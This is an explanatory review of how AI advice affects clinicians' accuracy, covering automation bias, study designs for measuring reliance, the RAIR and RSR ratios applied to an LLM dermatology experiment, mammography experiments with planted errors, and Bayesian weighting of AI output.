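# Human-AI collaboration in clinical decisions: effects on accuracy, cognitive load and equity between patient groups

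## What AI advice to clinicians is and why its effect is uncertain

Doctors, nurses and other clinicians increasingly see output from artificial intelligence (AI) systems when they make decisions. A radiologist may read a mammogram on which software has already circled a suspicious area, and a hospital doctor may type a summary of a puzzling case into a chatbot and get back a list of diagnoses. AI advice is any such output given to a clinician who makes the final decision. Decisions made with AI advice are called assisted, and those made without it are called unaided.

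Clinical decision support is the older name for the field. *Human Factors and Technological Characteristics Influencing the Interaction of Medical Professionals* (Knop, Weber and colleagues, 2022) describes such systems in emergency medicine, dermatology, radiology and primary care. Some suggest a diagnosis, while others check prescriptions or simulate treatments. Many early systems applied rules written by experts. Newer ones learn patterns from data, and those that keep learning may later answer the same question differently, so an evaluation can go out of date.

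### The forms advice takes

In radiology and endoscopy, AI advice often comes as a mark on the image. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls software that makes these marks computer-assisted detection. Computer-assisted diagnosis software also describes the finding. RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI*, a guide to US regulation, gives the example of Brainomix 360 e-ASPECTS, which helps physicians characterise abnormal brain tissue on CT scans.

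A risk score is a number, such as the estimated chance that a patient is developing sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). Scores can look more authoritative than they are. Sánchez's (2026) narrative review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, cites an independent test of a sepsis model that hospitals were already using. The model scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of patients with sepsis from those without it.

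An alert interrupts the user's work. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulated prescribing system built for an experiment. After the user entered a drug, a warning appeared, and the user had to remove the drug or give a reason for overriding the warning.

Written answers come from large language models (LLMs), AI systems that read and write text, such as the models behind ChatGPT. These answers are harder to judge than a mark or a score because one paragraph can contain both a sound diagnosis and an invented fact. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease consultation, notes that users easily overlook invented facts.

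### When the advice arrives

Clinicians can receive the same advice at different points in a decision. *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (2023), a systematic review of experiments in many fields, groups the experiments by when the person sees the AI's advice. In the "AI-first" pattern, the person sees it before forming a view, or together with the case. In the "AI-follow" pattern, the person gives an answer, then sees the AI's answer and may revise their own. In other experiments, the person sees the advice only on request. Among the healthcare experiments in the review, AI-first is more common than AI-follow.

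It may help to have clinicians form their own hypotheses before they see the AI's advice, since an early suggestion may anchor their later judgments. Sánchez describes well-judged reliance as forming hypotheses, then consulting the system, then checking any disagreement. But he presents this as a conceptual framework, and nobody has estimated its proposed effects. Forming hypotheses first also takes extra time.

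AI can also determine which cases a human sees, or sees soonest. Triage software reorders the queue, and RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence-based Software* stresses that such products may only flag and prioritise patients, not detect or diagnose disease. Sánchez describes a trial of autonomous screening in 900 people with diabetes, in which a deep-learning system looked for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, and no specialist checked the images. If such a system wrongly clears a patient, no clinician sees the image, so there is no assisted decision to study.

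### Why the accuracy of the AI does not settle the accuracy of its user

Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a person or system correctly identifies, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom they correctly clear. The retinal system had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, so it missed about 13 of every 100 people with the disease and wrongly flagged about 9 of every 100 without it.

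Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease. An AI system with a sensitivity and specificity of 90% correctly flags 90 of the sick patients and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 healthy ones. An unaided clinician correctly flags 80 of the sick and also wrongly flags 90 of the healthy. If the two make their mistakes independently, the AI catches 90% of the sick patients whom the clinician misses, just as it catches 90% of the others. They then disagree about 188 patients, and the accuracy of the final diagnoses depends on how the clinician resolves those disagreements.

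| How the decision comes about | Sick patients found (of 100) | False alarms (of 900) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct decisions (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 80 | 90 | 80% | 90% | 890 |
| AI alone | 90 | 90 | 90% | 90% | 900 |
| Clinician acts if either one flags the patient | 98 | 171 | 98% | 81% | 827 |
| Clinician acts only if both flag the patient | 72 | 9 | 72% | 99% | 963 |
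| Clinician sides with whoever is right, every time | 98 | 9 | 98% | 99% | 989 |
| Clinician sides with whoever is wrong, every time | 72 | 171 | 72% | 81% | 801 |

Assisted decisions can be right anywhere from 80.1% to 98.9% of the time, even though the AI and the clinician's own skill are the same throughout. A hospital that knows the AI is right 90% of the time still cannot tell where in that range its staff will fall. The table also shows why a single accuracy figure can mislead. If the clinician acts only when both agree, 963 decisions are correct, but 28 sick people go undiagnosed, eight more than the clinician would have missed alone. The number of correct decisions is still high because healthy patients outnumber sick ones nine to one.

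The errors of an AI and a doctor are unlikely to be fully independent. A faint tumour is hard for both software and radiologist to detect, and advice can correct fewer mistakes when both fail on the same patients. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models this problem mathematically. It distinguishes cases in which advice improves the human's decisions (augmentation), cases in which it worsens them (impairment), cases in which the AI should decide alone (automation), and cases in which the assisted human outperforms both the human alone and the AI alone (complementarity). The "correlation neglect" in its subtitle means treating the AI's opinion as new evidence when it rests largely on information the doctor has already used. In the model, when this overlap is high, either the human alone or the AI alone always does better than the assisted human. The model describes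 idealised decision-makers, so researchers still have to measure how much overlap there is between a particular doctor and a particular product.

Trials with clinicians have had mixed results. Sánchez reports a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning in written cases, against 74% for doctors without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Developers have since replaced that model several times, so the trial provides little evidence of how much today's models help. It does show that a system can score much higher than the doctors who use it. Results were better in breast screening. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI-supported reading had a sensitivity of 80.5%, against 73.8% for standard reading by two radiologists, and specificity was 98.5% in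 both arms.

Much of the literature cannot be used to judge how AI advice affects clinicians' decisions. Knop and colleagues read 101 articles in full and could use only seven, partly because so many studies only compared the accuracy of an AI system with that of human raters. US regulatory practice already distinguishes a system's own accuracy from its effect on clinicians. According to RAPS, makers of diagnostic imaging software should test the product on its own and also run a reader study, in which clinicians judge a fixed set of cases whose correct answers are known.

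### Automation bias and its opposite

The worry that people will follow wrong advice from machines came to medicine from aviation. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 simulation of an engine fire in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning. Three quarters of the pilots did so, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist. In a 1998 paper on computerised cockpits, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues described automation bias as the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It is the tendency to accept automated output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it.

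AI advice can lead clinicians to make commission errors, where they act on wrong advice, and omission errors, where they miss a problem because the system did not flag it.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students performed simulated flight tasks, half of them with an automated aid that prompted them about events and half without. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although the experimenters had told them that the aid was fallible and that the gauges beside it were always right. They did so even though they underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%. The group with the aid still did better overall, with 88.67 correct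 responses out of 100 compared with 83.68. The participants were undergraduates in a laboratory, not pilots, but the same combination of better average performance and new errors also appears in medicine.

*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011; in print 2012) is an early landmark systematic review, and Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), gives a fuller account. Out of 13,821 papers, 74 studies qualified, including 26 from aviation and 30 from healthcare. Four of the healthcare studies, published between 1995 and 2009, were similar enough to pool. Three tested computer readings of electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) and one tested electronic drug orders. Clinicians who received wrong output decided wrongly in 54% of cases, against 42% for clinicians who judged the same material without it,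 a relative increase of 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%). Many of the people who err after bad advice would have erred anyway, so the 54% alone would overstate the harm done by the computer.

Goddard then ran an experiment with 26 British general practitioners. For each fictional patient, the doctor wrote a prescription, saw advice from a simulated system that was right 70% of the time, and could then change the prescription. Correct prescriptions rose from 50.4% to 58.3% of the 520 cases. The doctors changed a wrong prescription to a right one in 13.1% of cases and a right prescription to a wrong one in 5.2%.

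Lyell and colleagues found much larger effects in a 2017 study of 120 medical students using simulated prescribing alerts. Every case contained one dangerous prescription. Students missed it in 49% of cases without alerts, 8% with correct alerts, and 78% when the system failed to warn them about it. In those last cases the system also raised a false alarm about a safe drug, and students left that drug out 64% of the time, compared with 7% without alerts. They had been told to double-check and could open a drug reference with one click. But the participants were students, and in the faulty condition the system was wrong about both drugs in every case, a higher error rate than a hospital would tolerate for long. The figures show that the effect exists but are poor estimates of how often it happens on a ward.

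These older systems were mostly rule-based or simulated, but the problem persists with language models. Sánchez cites a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled physicians trained in AI literacy. However, automation bias does not always occur: Goddard mentions a 2001 imaging study that found none, mostly because the software's false marks were easy to dismiss and fell on spots that human readers would not have suspected.

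Researchers disagree about what causes automation bias. One explanation is that people save effort by not looking at the other evidence. Another is that they look and see the contradiction, but trust the machine too much and defer to it anyway. Jovchevski and colleagues call the first weak automation bias and the second strong automation bias. The distinction matters because a reminder to check will do little for a clinician who has already checked. Improving the software won't fully solve the problem either. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a mistake when the system has generally been reliable, when they are juggling several tasks and when their shift is nearly over.

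Over-reliance is broader than automation bias and covers any case in which a clinician follows wrong advice. A doctor who has no evidence against the advice may reasonably follow it and still harm the patient. Under-reliance, sometimes called automation neglect, means disregarding correct advice. The GPT-4 trial may be an example, since the doctors did much worse than the model, but they may also have prompted it less well than the researchers did. If a hospital reduces over-reliance by making its staff suspicious of all advice, under-reliance will increase, so researchers now measure the two separately, with a ratio for each.

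### What the evidence has to answer

Measuring whether AI advice makes clinicians more accurate requires comparing their decisions with and without it. Besides the average change in accuracy, the comparison has to show how many decisions the advice corrected and how many it made wrong. A tool that corrects thirteen decisions and makes five wrong may be worth using for minor prescriptions but not for cancer diagnoses.

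Cognitive load is the mental effort a task demands. AI advice can lower it by pointing to the right place, but can also raise it because someone has to check the output. Goddard notes that some critics consider a system less useful if its advice needs checking. AI can also reduce the number of tasks without reducing the effort each one takes. In MASAI, AI support cut the screen-reading workload by 44%, but that figure does not measure how tiring the remaining work was. Skitka's students found their task equally difficult with and without the automated aid.

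AI advice may not benefit all patient groups equally. An AI system can be less accurate for some patients than for others, and clinicians may be quicker to accept or reject its advice for some of them. Either could widen an equity gap (a difference between groups in accuracy, error rate or health outcome) even while the average improves. Researchers can detect this only by comparing the effect of the advice across groups, and some populations are barely in the data. Sánchez searched four databases in three languages, with a separate search for Latin America, and found no eligible study from the region.

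## How studies measure whether advice helps or harms

A doctor cannot assess the same patient with and without the AI's output at the same moment, so to measure the effect of advice, researchers have to compare the aided decision with a separate unaided one. This may be the doctor's own answer a minute earlier, the same doctor's answer a month apart, or the answers of other doctors. Each comparison introduces its own errors. Many studies make no such comparison. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review by Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), covers 140 studies, of which only 86 compared human decisions with and without AI.

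### Before and after, in one sitting

In the most direct design, a clinician gives an answer for a case, sees the AI's advice and answers again. Researchers can then check whether each changed answer was an improvement. Remembering the case is not a problem in this design, because the second answer builds on the first look.

The weakness of having people answer before and after seeing the AI's advice is that some would correct a mistake after another minute's thought, even without the advice. Researchers will credit the AI with those corrections unless another group answers twice without advice.

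Committing to an answer may also make people reluctant to change it. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. The AI averaged the output of eight neural networks to mark each finding as present or absent. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's results together with the image. The other eight recorded provisional diagnoses before seeing them. These eight then changed only 70 of their 10,560 judgements, which Fogliato and colleagues put at 5% of their initial disagreements with the AI. When the AI marked a finding as present, radiologists who saw its results from the start reported the finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who recorded provisional diagnoses first.

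On findings that radiologists seldom dispute, those who saw the AI's advice at once were more accurate than those who answered first when the AI was right (96% against 94%) and less accurate when it was wrong (62% against 66%). These differences are uncertain because the study had so few participants, but they suggest that before-and-after experiments understate how far advice sways clinicians who see it from the start, whether it is right or wrong. Clinicians' reluctance to change an initial answer also varies. In a 2026 experiment with physicians, worked through below, participants changed their answer in more than half of the cases where either the physician or the AI was right and the other was wrong.

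### The same cases twice, weeks apart

In a crossover reader study, each clinician judges each case twice, once with AI and once without. A gap between the two readings, called the washout, gives them time to forget the cases. In *A multicenter study of artificial intelligence-aided software*, 16 readers each judged 30 prostate MRI cases twice, four weeks apart. They had AI for 15 cases in the first session and for the other 15 in the second, so anything they remembered helped both conditions about equally. A multi-reader multi-case study is one in which several readers judge a set of cases under each condition, as *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* explains.

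In *Memory bias in observer-performance literature*, Haygood, Smith and Sun (2018) examined 68 imaging experiments in which readers' memory of the images could distort the result. The median gap between readings of the same images was 14 days, and in 15 experiments at least one condition came at the same point in the order for every reader. If the reading with AI always comes second, anything readers remember from the first reading makes the AI look more helpful than it is. Earlier experiments had found that readers recognized images slightly better than chance after gaps of up to a few days and had no conscious memory of them after 50 days, so the bias from a two-week gap is probably small.

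Some researchers still keep the order of readings fixed. *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities* (2026) compared two settings of chest X-ray software. Six radiologists read every image four times over two sessions a month apart. In both sessions they read the images unaided first, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not control for repeated exposure.

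The mix of cases is a bigger worry. About 0.3% of screening mammograms show cancer, so a realistic test set would need thousands of normal images to include enough cancers to study. Researchers therefore use sets with a much higher proportion of disease. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a 2025 review, lists three chest X-ray studies in which 18%, 39% and 70% of the images showed a cancer or nodule.

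Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, compared how often radiologists miss cancers in their ordinary work and in a laboratory test where half the cases have cancer. Over nine months they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. Six of those radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers at work and 12% in the laboratory. Cancer was rarer at work, but that may not explain the whole gap, because in the laboratory the radiologists also knew that they were in a study and that a miss would hurt nobody. If unaided readers miss fewer cancers in a test than at work, the AI has fewer misses to correct in the test, and a reader study may understate its benefit.

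Test sets with a high proportion of cancer cases also make the AI's flags more reliable than they would be in a clinic. If software has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, then 90% of its flags are right when half of the patients have cancer, but only 8% are right when one in 100 does. A reader in the test therefore has good reason to follow a flag. But a radiologist in a screening clinic soon learns that most flags are false, so researchers who find over-reliance in one setting can't assume it in the other.

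*Systematic review of the performance evaluation of clinicians* (Nuutinen and Leskelä, 2023) covers 29 experiments that tested clinicians with and without AI. In 22 of them, the screen showed nothing about the patient's background, which might have helped clinicians notice when the AI was wrong. Most of the experiments had between 2 and 16 participants, and none of the research teams explained how they chose their sample size.

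### Separate groups, and whole clinics

Researchers can instead randomise clinicians to work with or without AI, so that nobody sees a case twice or has to commit to an answer before seeing the advice. Because clinicians differ in skill, this design needs more of them than a crossover does. It also doesn't show whether the advice changed an individual clinician's answer. The GPT-4 trial compared groups in this way and found a two-point difference, which could mean that the advice changed almost no answers, or that it corrected many and made nearly as many wrong.

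Good AI systems rarely give wrong advice, so researchers often plant errors to study its effects, as some do in trials of language models on written cases. The supplement to *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* lists 26 healthcare experiments, 5 of which used a mock-up in place of a working AI system, which lets the researchers decide how often the advice is wrong. Researchers can then see how people respond to a bad recommendation, and use the group without AI to see how hard the same cases are without advice. But planted errors are usually far more frequent than real ones, as in the 2017 prescribing experiment, and participants who notice them may become warier than they would be at work.

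In ordinary care, a doctor who used AI in the morning may read cases differently without it in the afternoon, and colleagues pass on what they learn. A cluster-randomised trial addresses this by randomising clinicians, wards or clinics instead of individual patients. It can run for months, testing the tool at the real rate of disease and with its real errors, and can track patient outcomes.

A trial that randomises clinics needs more patients than one that randomises individuals, because patients at the same clinic tend to resemble each other, so each adds less information than an independent patient would. With m patients per clinic and a correlation of ρ between those within a clinic, it needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many. If 20 clinics contribute 50 patients each and the correlation is 0.05, this factor is 3.45, so the 1,000 patients provide about as much information as 290 independent ones.

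Staff in such a trial know whether they have the AI, and usually nobody records what they would have decided without it. The correct diagnosis may also remain unknown when a clinician clears a patient and orders no further tests. Measuring health outcomes avoids that problem, but few researchers do it. Strong and colleagues found that four of 26 studies of treatment decisions judged effectiveness by patients' clinical outcomes.

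### Better than the clinician, or better than both

A full comparison tests the clinician alone, the AI alone, and the clinician with the AI. Researchers often leave out the test of the AI alone. Strong and colleagues counted 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, and only 36 of these also reported how the AI did by itself.

If assisted clinicians outperform unaided ones in a well-designed study, the advice helped. That may be all a hospital needs to know if a clinician will make the decision in any case. A stronger claim is that assisted clinicians also outperform the AI alone, which is called complementarity. This requires clinicians to overrule the AI's mistakes more often than they overrule its correct answers. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explaining the AI's output rarely produces complementarity. A clinician with poor unaided accuracy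 can improve greatly with a good system and still be less accurate than the system alone. The finding that "AI improved accuracy" therefore doesn't show whether the clinician made the final decision better or worse than the AI's own answer.

The choice of measure can also change a study's conclusion. In the experiment with dog X-rays, the AI alone was 94% accurate, compared with 91% for radiologists who saw its output at once and 90% for those who committed to an answer before seeing it. But only 91 of the 1,320 possible findings were present, so declaring every dog free of all of them would have scored 93%. The AI raised fewer false alarms than the two groups of radiologists (6%, against 8% and 9%) but missed more of the findings that were present (18%, against 16% and 17%). Whether the AI did better depends on how much worse a missed finding is than a false alarm.

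### One experiment, decision by decision

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a before-and-after experiment with 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. Their AI system, CORA, searched clinical guidelines and a textbook, then gave an answer together with the passages it had used. Llama-4 Scout, an LLM from Meta, generated the answers, and the errors in them were real mistakes rather than ones the researchers had planted. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each one, they chose an answer alone, saw CORA's answer and passages, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and then kept or changed their own.

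Across 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse.

| | Right with advice | Wrong with advice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right unaided | 498 | 23 | 521 |
| Wrong unaided | 110 | 105 | 215 |
| Total | 608 | 128 | 736 |

The physicians corrected 110 answers and spoiled 23. The net gain is 87 right answers, or 11.8 percentage points.

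These counts alone don't show how well the physicians used the advice, because they depend on how often CORA was right. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two ratios that separate the two things. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers cases where the clinician was first wrong and the AI right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers cases where the clinician was first right and the AI wrong. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the formal definitions, which amount to this:

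RAIR = cases in which the clinician switched to the AI's right answer ÷ all cases in which the clinician was first wrong and the AI right

RSR = cases in which the clinician kept the right answer ÷ all cases in which the clinician was first right and the AI wrong

In 171 cases, physicians were wrong at first and CORA was right. They switched to CORA's answer in 110 of these, so RAIR was 64.3% (95% confidence interval 56.9% to 71.4%). In another 48 cases, physicians were right at first and CORA was wrong. They kept their own answer in 31 of these, so RSR was 64.6% (95% confidence interval 51.0% to 78.4%).

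Ideally both ratios would be 100%. Someone who always follows the AI has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and someone who ignores it has the reverse. The rate at which people agree with the AI doesn't show whether their reliance is good or bad, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) makes this point about common measures of adoption. That review of experiments on AI-assisted decisions found ten studies that used RAIR and nine that used RSR.

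The two ratios leave out some cases. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) lays out the possible sequences of first answer, advice and final answer. Subtraction from the published counts gives the number of decisions in each:

| First answer | CORA's answer | Final answer | Decisions | Where it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | 110 | RAIR, as a success |
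| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 61 | RAIR, as a failure |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 31 | RSR, as a success |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 17 | RSR, as a failure |
| Right | Right | Right | 467 | Neither |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 6 | Neither |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 44 | Neither |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Neither |

CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. Physicians with CORA were more accurate than physicians alone but about five percentage points less accurate than CORA alone, a shortfall Chanda and colleagues acknowledge. Whether the physicians' reliance on CORA was "appropriate" depends on the definition. Chanda and colleagues consider it appropriate because both ratios were well above zero. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* describes a stricter reading of the same framework, in which reliance is appropriate only if the pair achieves complementarity,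 so these physicians' reliance would not qualify.

The study had no group that reconsidered without advice, so it can't rule out the second-look problem, since some physicians might have corrected themselves anyway. But when CORA was wrong too, none of the 44 wrong answers became right (last row). This is some evidence that second thoughts alone explain little of the gain, though those may have been the hardest questions, and CORA's wrong answer may have led physicians away from the right one.

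Studies also report over-reliance and under-reliance as plain rates, which depend heavily on the denominator. If over-reliance means ending up wrong when the AI was wrong, the rate here is 61 of 92 cases, or 66%. That count includes 44 cases in which the physician was wrong from the start, perhaps with a different wrong answer from CORA's. If over-reliance instead means giving up a right answer for the AI's wrong one, the rate is 17 of the 48 cases in which the physician was right at first, or 35%.

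### When the same reliance does harm

The ratios make it possible to work out what would happen with a better or worse AI system. The change in accuracy is what clinicians gain by adopting right advice, minus what they lose by adopting wrong advice, minus any other reversals:

Net change = (share of cases with clinician wrong, AI right) × RAIR − (share with clinician right, AI wrong) × (1 − RSR) − other reversals

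For CORA this gives:

171/736 × 0.643 − 48/736 × 0.354 − 6/736 = 0.149 − 0.023 − 0.008 = 0.118

The result is again 11.8 points. In the six other reversals, the physician's initial answer and CORA's answer were both right, but the physician's final answer was wrong.

With those six excluded, advice does net harm if there are more than about 1.8 cases where the clinician is right and the AI is wrong for every case where the reverse is true. This break-even ratio is RAIR ÷ (1 − RSR), or 0.643 ÷ 0.354. The experiment was far below it, with 48 cases where the clinician was right and the AI was wrong, and 171 where the reverse was true.

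The AI and the clinician are equally accurate when cases where only the AI is right are as common as cases where only the clinician is right. If the second kind is more common, but less than 1.8 times as common, the AI would be less accurate than these physicians but would still improve their decisions, because they adopt correct advice more readily than wrong advice.

The same calculation shows how planted errors can reverse a result. Suppose researchers made the advice wrong in half of all cases, chosen at random, and the physicians kept the same unaided accuracy, RAIR and RSR. The physicians' unaided answer would be wrong and the advice right in 14.6% of cases, and the reverse would be true in 35.4%. Accuracy would fall by about three percentage points instead of rising by nearly twelve. The calculation holds the physicians' behaviour fixed to isolate the effect of the error rate. In practice,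 they might become more suspicious of such a poor system, which would raise RSR and lower RAIR.

A better system would shift the balance the other way by making harmful cases even rarer. Running on GPT-5, a stronger model from OpenAI, CORA scored 93.0% on the larger set of questions from which the experiment drew. But RSR could fall at the same time if physicians got used to a system that was nearly always right.

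### What the two ratios hide

An RSR of 64.6% suggests physicians who resist wrong advice about two times in three. Almost none of the cases behind it looked like that. Chanda and colleagues split the decisions by whether the physician had judged at least one cited passage to support CORA's answer:

| | At least one passage judged supportive | No passage judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR (adopted right advice) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
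| RSR (resisted wrong advice) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when the passages seemed to support a wrong answer, and in 2 of 25 cases when no passage seemed to.

Physicians still have reason to consider citations, because perceived support was a useful guide to whether CORA was right. On questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when the majority saw support and 65.8% when they did not. Following perceived support also helped more often than it harmed, with 93 corrected answers and 15 spoiled ones in the left-hand column. However, a passage can concern the right disease or drug without establishing the answer, and the physicians did not reliably tell the difference. Chanda and colleagues argue that such a passage may be more dangerous than none, because it makes a wrong answer look verifiable.

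The evidence that citations caused the deference is weaker than the size of the gap suggests. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and nobody randomised the level of support. A physician who was unsure of the first answer, or whom CORA had already persuaded, may have been more willing to call a passage supportive and to switch answers. The groups are also small. With 23 cases, one decision moves the percentage by more than four points, and the confidence interval for the 34.8% runs from 17.2% to 52.6%.

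The setting was also unusual, because the physicians answered multiple-choice dermatology questions without a patient and weren't allowed to look anything up. They had to judge every passage before they could go on, which a busy doctor may never do. The researchers had highlighted the relevant sentences and removed the names of the sources. They had also left out more than half of the original questions because CORA's search did not find enough material for them, so the results cover only questions where CORA had enough to cite. Every physician saw citations, so the experiment can't show how the same answers would have fared without them.

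Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would distinguish between these explanations. It would pair right and wrong answers with passages that support the answer, contradict it or merely share its topic, and would also include answers with no passages.

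## Experiments with radiologists, pathologists and other image readers

Reader studies have produced evidence of both over-reliance and under-reliance, sometimes within the same specialty. In radiology, much of the concern about over-reliance goes back to *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which reported that wrong advice misled even very experienced radiologists in an experiment.

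### Mammograms with planted errors

In this experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast findings that guides follow-up. A simulated AI system suggested a category for each mammogram and could display a heat map over the image. Its first ten suggestions were correct, and the researchers made 12 of the next 40 incorrect. The group sizes below come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, which publishes the journal.

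| Radiologists' experience | Number | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Inexperienced radiologists were more likely than experienced ones to follow a suggestion that was too high. Their average bias score on those cases was 4.0, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced radiologists and 1.2 for very experienced ones.

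Wrong advice probably accounts for only part of the fall in accuracy from 80% to 20%. Nobody rated the mammograms unaided, so the figures compare images with right suggestions to different images with wrong ones. BI-RADS categories are also hard to agree on. Even with the right category on the screen, the radiologists chose a different one about a fifth of the time, so they would probably have misjudged several of the 12 mammograms without any advice.

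A wrong category does not always mean a wrong decision either. A woman returns to routine screening after a rating of category 1 (nothing found) or 2 (a benign finding), while category 4 usually leads to a biopsy. Yet rating a category 1 mammogram as 2 counts as an error, just as rating a category 2 mammogram as 4 does.

The overall damage also depends on how often the advice is wrong. If inexperienced radiologists treated both systems alike, the figures in the table imply that they would average 61.7% correct with a system that is wrong 30% of the time and 78.5% with one that is wrong 2% of the time.

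Other researchers have used similarly high AI error rates. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, a trade-press article, describes a mammography experiment with six readers in which half the cases were malignant and the AI was wrong in 30% of all cases. The researchers said their results showed that conflicting advice sways readers, but did not present them as an estimate of how often this happens in screening. Sánchez likewise treats simulated reading experiments as a source of hypotheses. The better results in MASAI came from a working system used on ordinary screening cases.

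### Chest X-rays and advice that brought no average gain

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) had professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions, and with and without contextual information that the AI did not have, such as the patient's history. The contextual information improved the radiologists' performance on average, but the AI's predictions did not. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight, an error known as automation neglect.

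The AI system was better than most of the radiologists, so poor AI performance does not explain this result. Ramesh, Manickavel and colleagues (2026), in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, summarise a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, and put the number of radiologists at 227. The AI outperformed 78% of them at ranking patients with a disease above patients without it, and 90% of them at stating probabilities close to the truth. At least 12% of the radiologists therefore ranked patients as well as the AI or better, but stated less accurate probabilities.

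The AI system dates from 2023 or earlier, so the experiment is weak evidence of how good current software is. The way radiologists process advice may have changed less than the software has. In the latest version of the paper, from August 2026, Agarwal and colleagues still attribute the missing gain to two mistakes. Radiologists underweighted the AI's predictions and treated them as statistically independent of what they had seen themselves.

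### How a Bayesian reader would use the advice

Bayes' rule shows what the radiologists should have done. Suppose that 10% of a clinic's patients have pneumonia. A radiologist looks at an X-ray and puts the probability at 30%, and the AI's output for the same image is 60%. (These numbers are invented.)

The calculation is easiest in odds, which are a probability divided by one minus that probability. The clinic's 10% becomes odds of 0.11, the radiologist's 30% becomes 0.43 and the AI's 60% becomes 1.5. The AI's evidence therefore raised the odds from 0.11 to 1.5, a factor of 13.5, which is called the likelihood ratio. If the AI's probabilities are accurate, an output of 60% is 13.5 times as common among patients with pneumonia as among patients without it.

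If the AI's evidence were independent of the radiologist's, the radiologist could multiply 0.43 by 13.5 to get odds of 5.8, or a probability of 85%. This would be higher than either estimate because two separate pieces of evidence favour pneumonia.

But the radiologist and the AI have looked at the same image, so their evidence overlaps. The correct factor takes this into account:

Final odds = radiologist's odds × (probability of the AI's output given pneumonia and the radiologist's evidence ÷ probability of the AI's output given no pneumonia and the radiologist's evidence)

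Suppose that, among patients to whom this radiologist would assign 30%, an AI output of 60% is six times as common in those with pneumonia as in those without it. Multiplying the radiologist's odds of 0.43 by this factor of six gives odds of 2.6, or a probability of 72%. If the AI's output added nothing to what the radiologist had seen, the factor would be 1 and the radiologist should stay at 30%.

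A radiologist who ignores the overlap starts from a factor of 13.5 instead of 6. Underweighting shrinks that factor, and one way to model this is to take the square root, which gives 3.7.

| How the radiologist uses the AI's 60% | Factor applied to the radiologist's odds | Final probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 1 | 30% |
| Ignores the overlap and underweights the AI | 3.7 | 61% |
| Allows for the overlap correctly | 6 | 72% |
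| Ignores the overlap and gives the AI full weight | 13.5 | 85% |

In this example the two mistakes partly cancel out, and the radiologist ends up too cautious. With greater overlap, the same habits would make the radiologist overreact. If the correct factor were 2, the probability should be 46%, but the radiologist would still arrive at 61%. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would therefore improve some decisions and worsen others.

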